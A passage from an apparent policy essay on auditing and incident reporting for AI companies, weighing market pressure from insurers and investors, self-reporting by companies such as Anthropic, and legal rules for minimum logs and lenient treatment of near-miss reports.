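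Insurers, investors and large customers could also pay for audits, or refuse to do business with a company that has not had one. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss such pressure as a way to spread auditing without waiting for a law. An insurer has a financial reason to want an accurate audit because it pays for accidents. But it will care mostly about losses its policy covers, and the policy may exclude a disaster too large for any insurer to pay for. An investor may not want to publish bad news about a company it owns shares in.

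### The case for leaving reporting to the companies

Companies understand their own systems best and can search them faster than any outsider. Anthropic, for example, searched about 481 million transcripts after discovering that it had missed an incident, and it did not need to negotiate access or expose its users' conversations to another organisation. If outside auditors had done the search, secrets could also have leaked from them. Methods for checking records are also immature, and a law that fixes a log format now could force companies to keep using a poor one.

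Forced disclosure may also make the records worse. If staff know that a regulator can read their incident reports, they may write less or discuss problems only aloud. A company might stop logging details that could later prove a violation. Voluntary reporting with little risk of punishment can produce more candid accounts, particularly of near misses that an overseer would otherwise never discover.

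These are good reasons to let companies make the first report and to treat honest mistakes leniently, but much weaker reasons to leave every report unchecked. Anthropic began its large search only after it found a gap in an earlier one while preparing material for METR. A company with more to hide could have stopped after the earlier search, and the public would have had no way to tell.

An AI law could also partly address the risk that companies will log less. It could specify a minimum log and treat missing entries as failures of the safeguard, much like the US rule on gaps in power plants' readings. It could also bar the use of informal notes and near-miss reports in penalties, so that staff could still write frankly.
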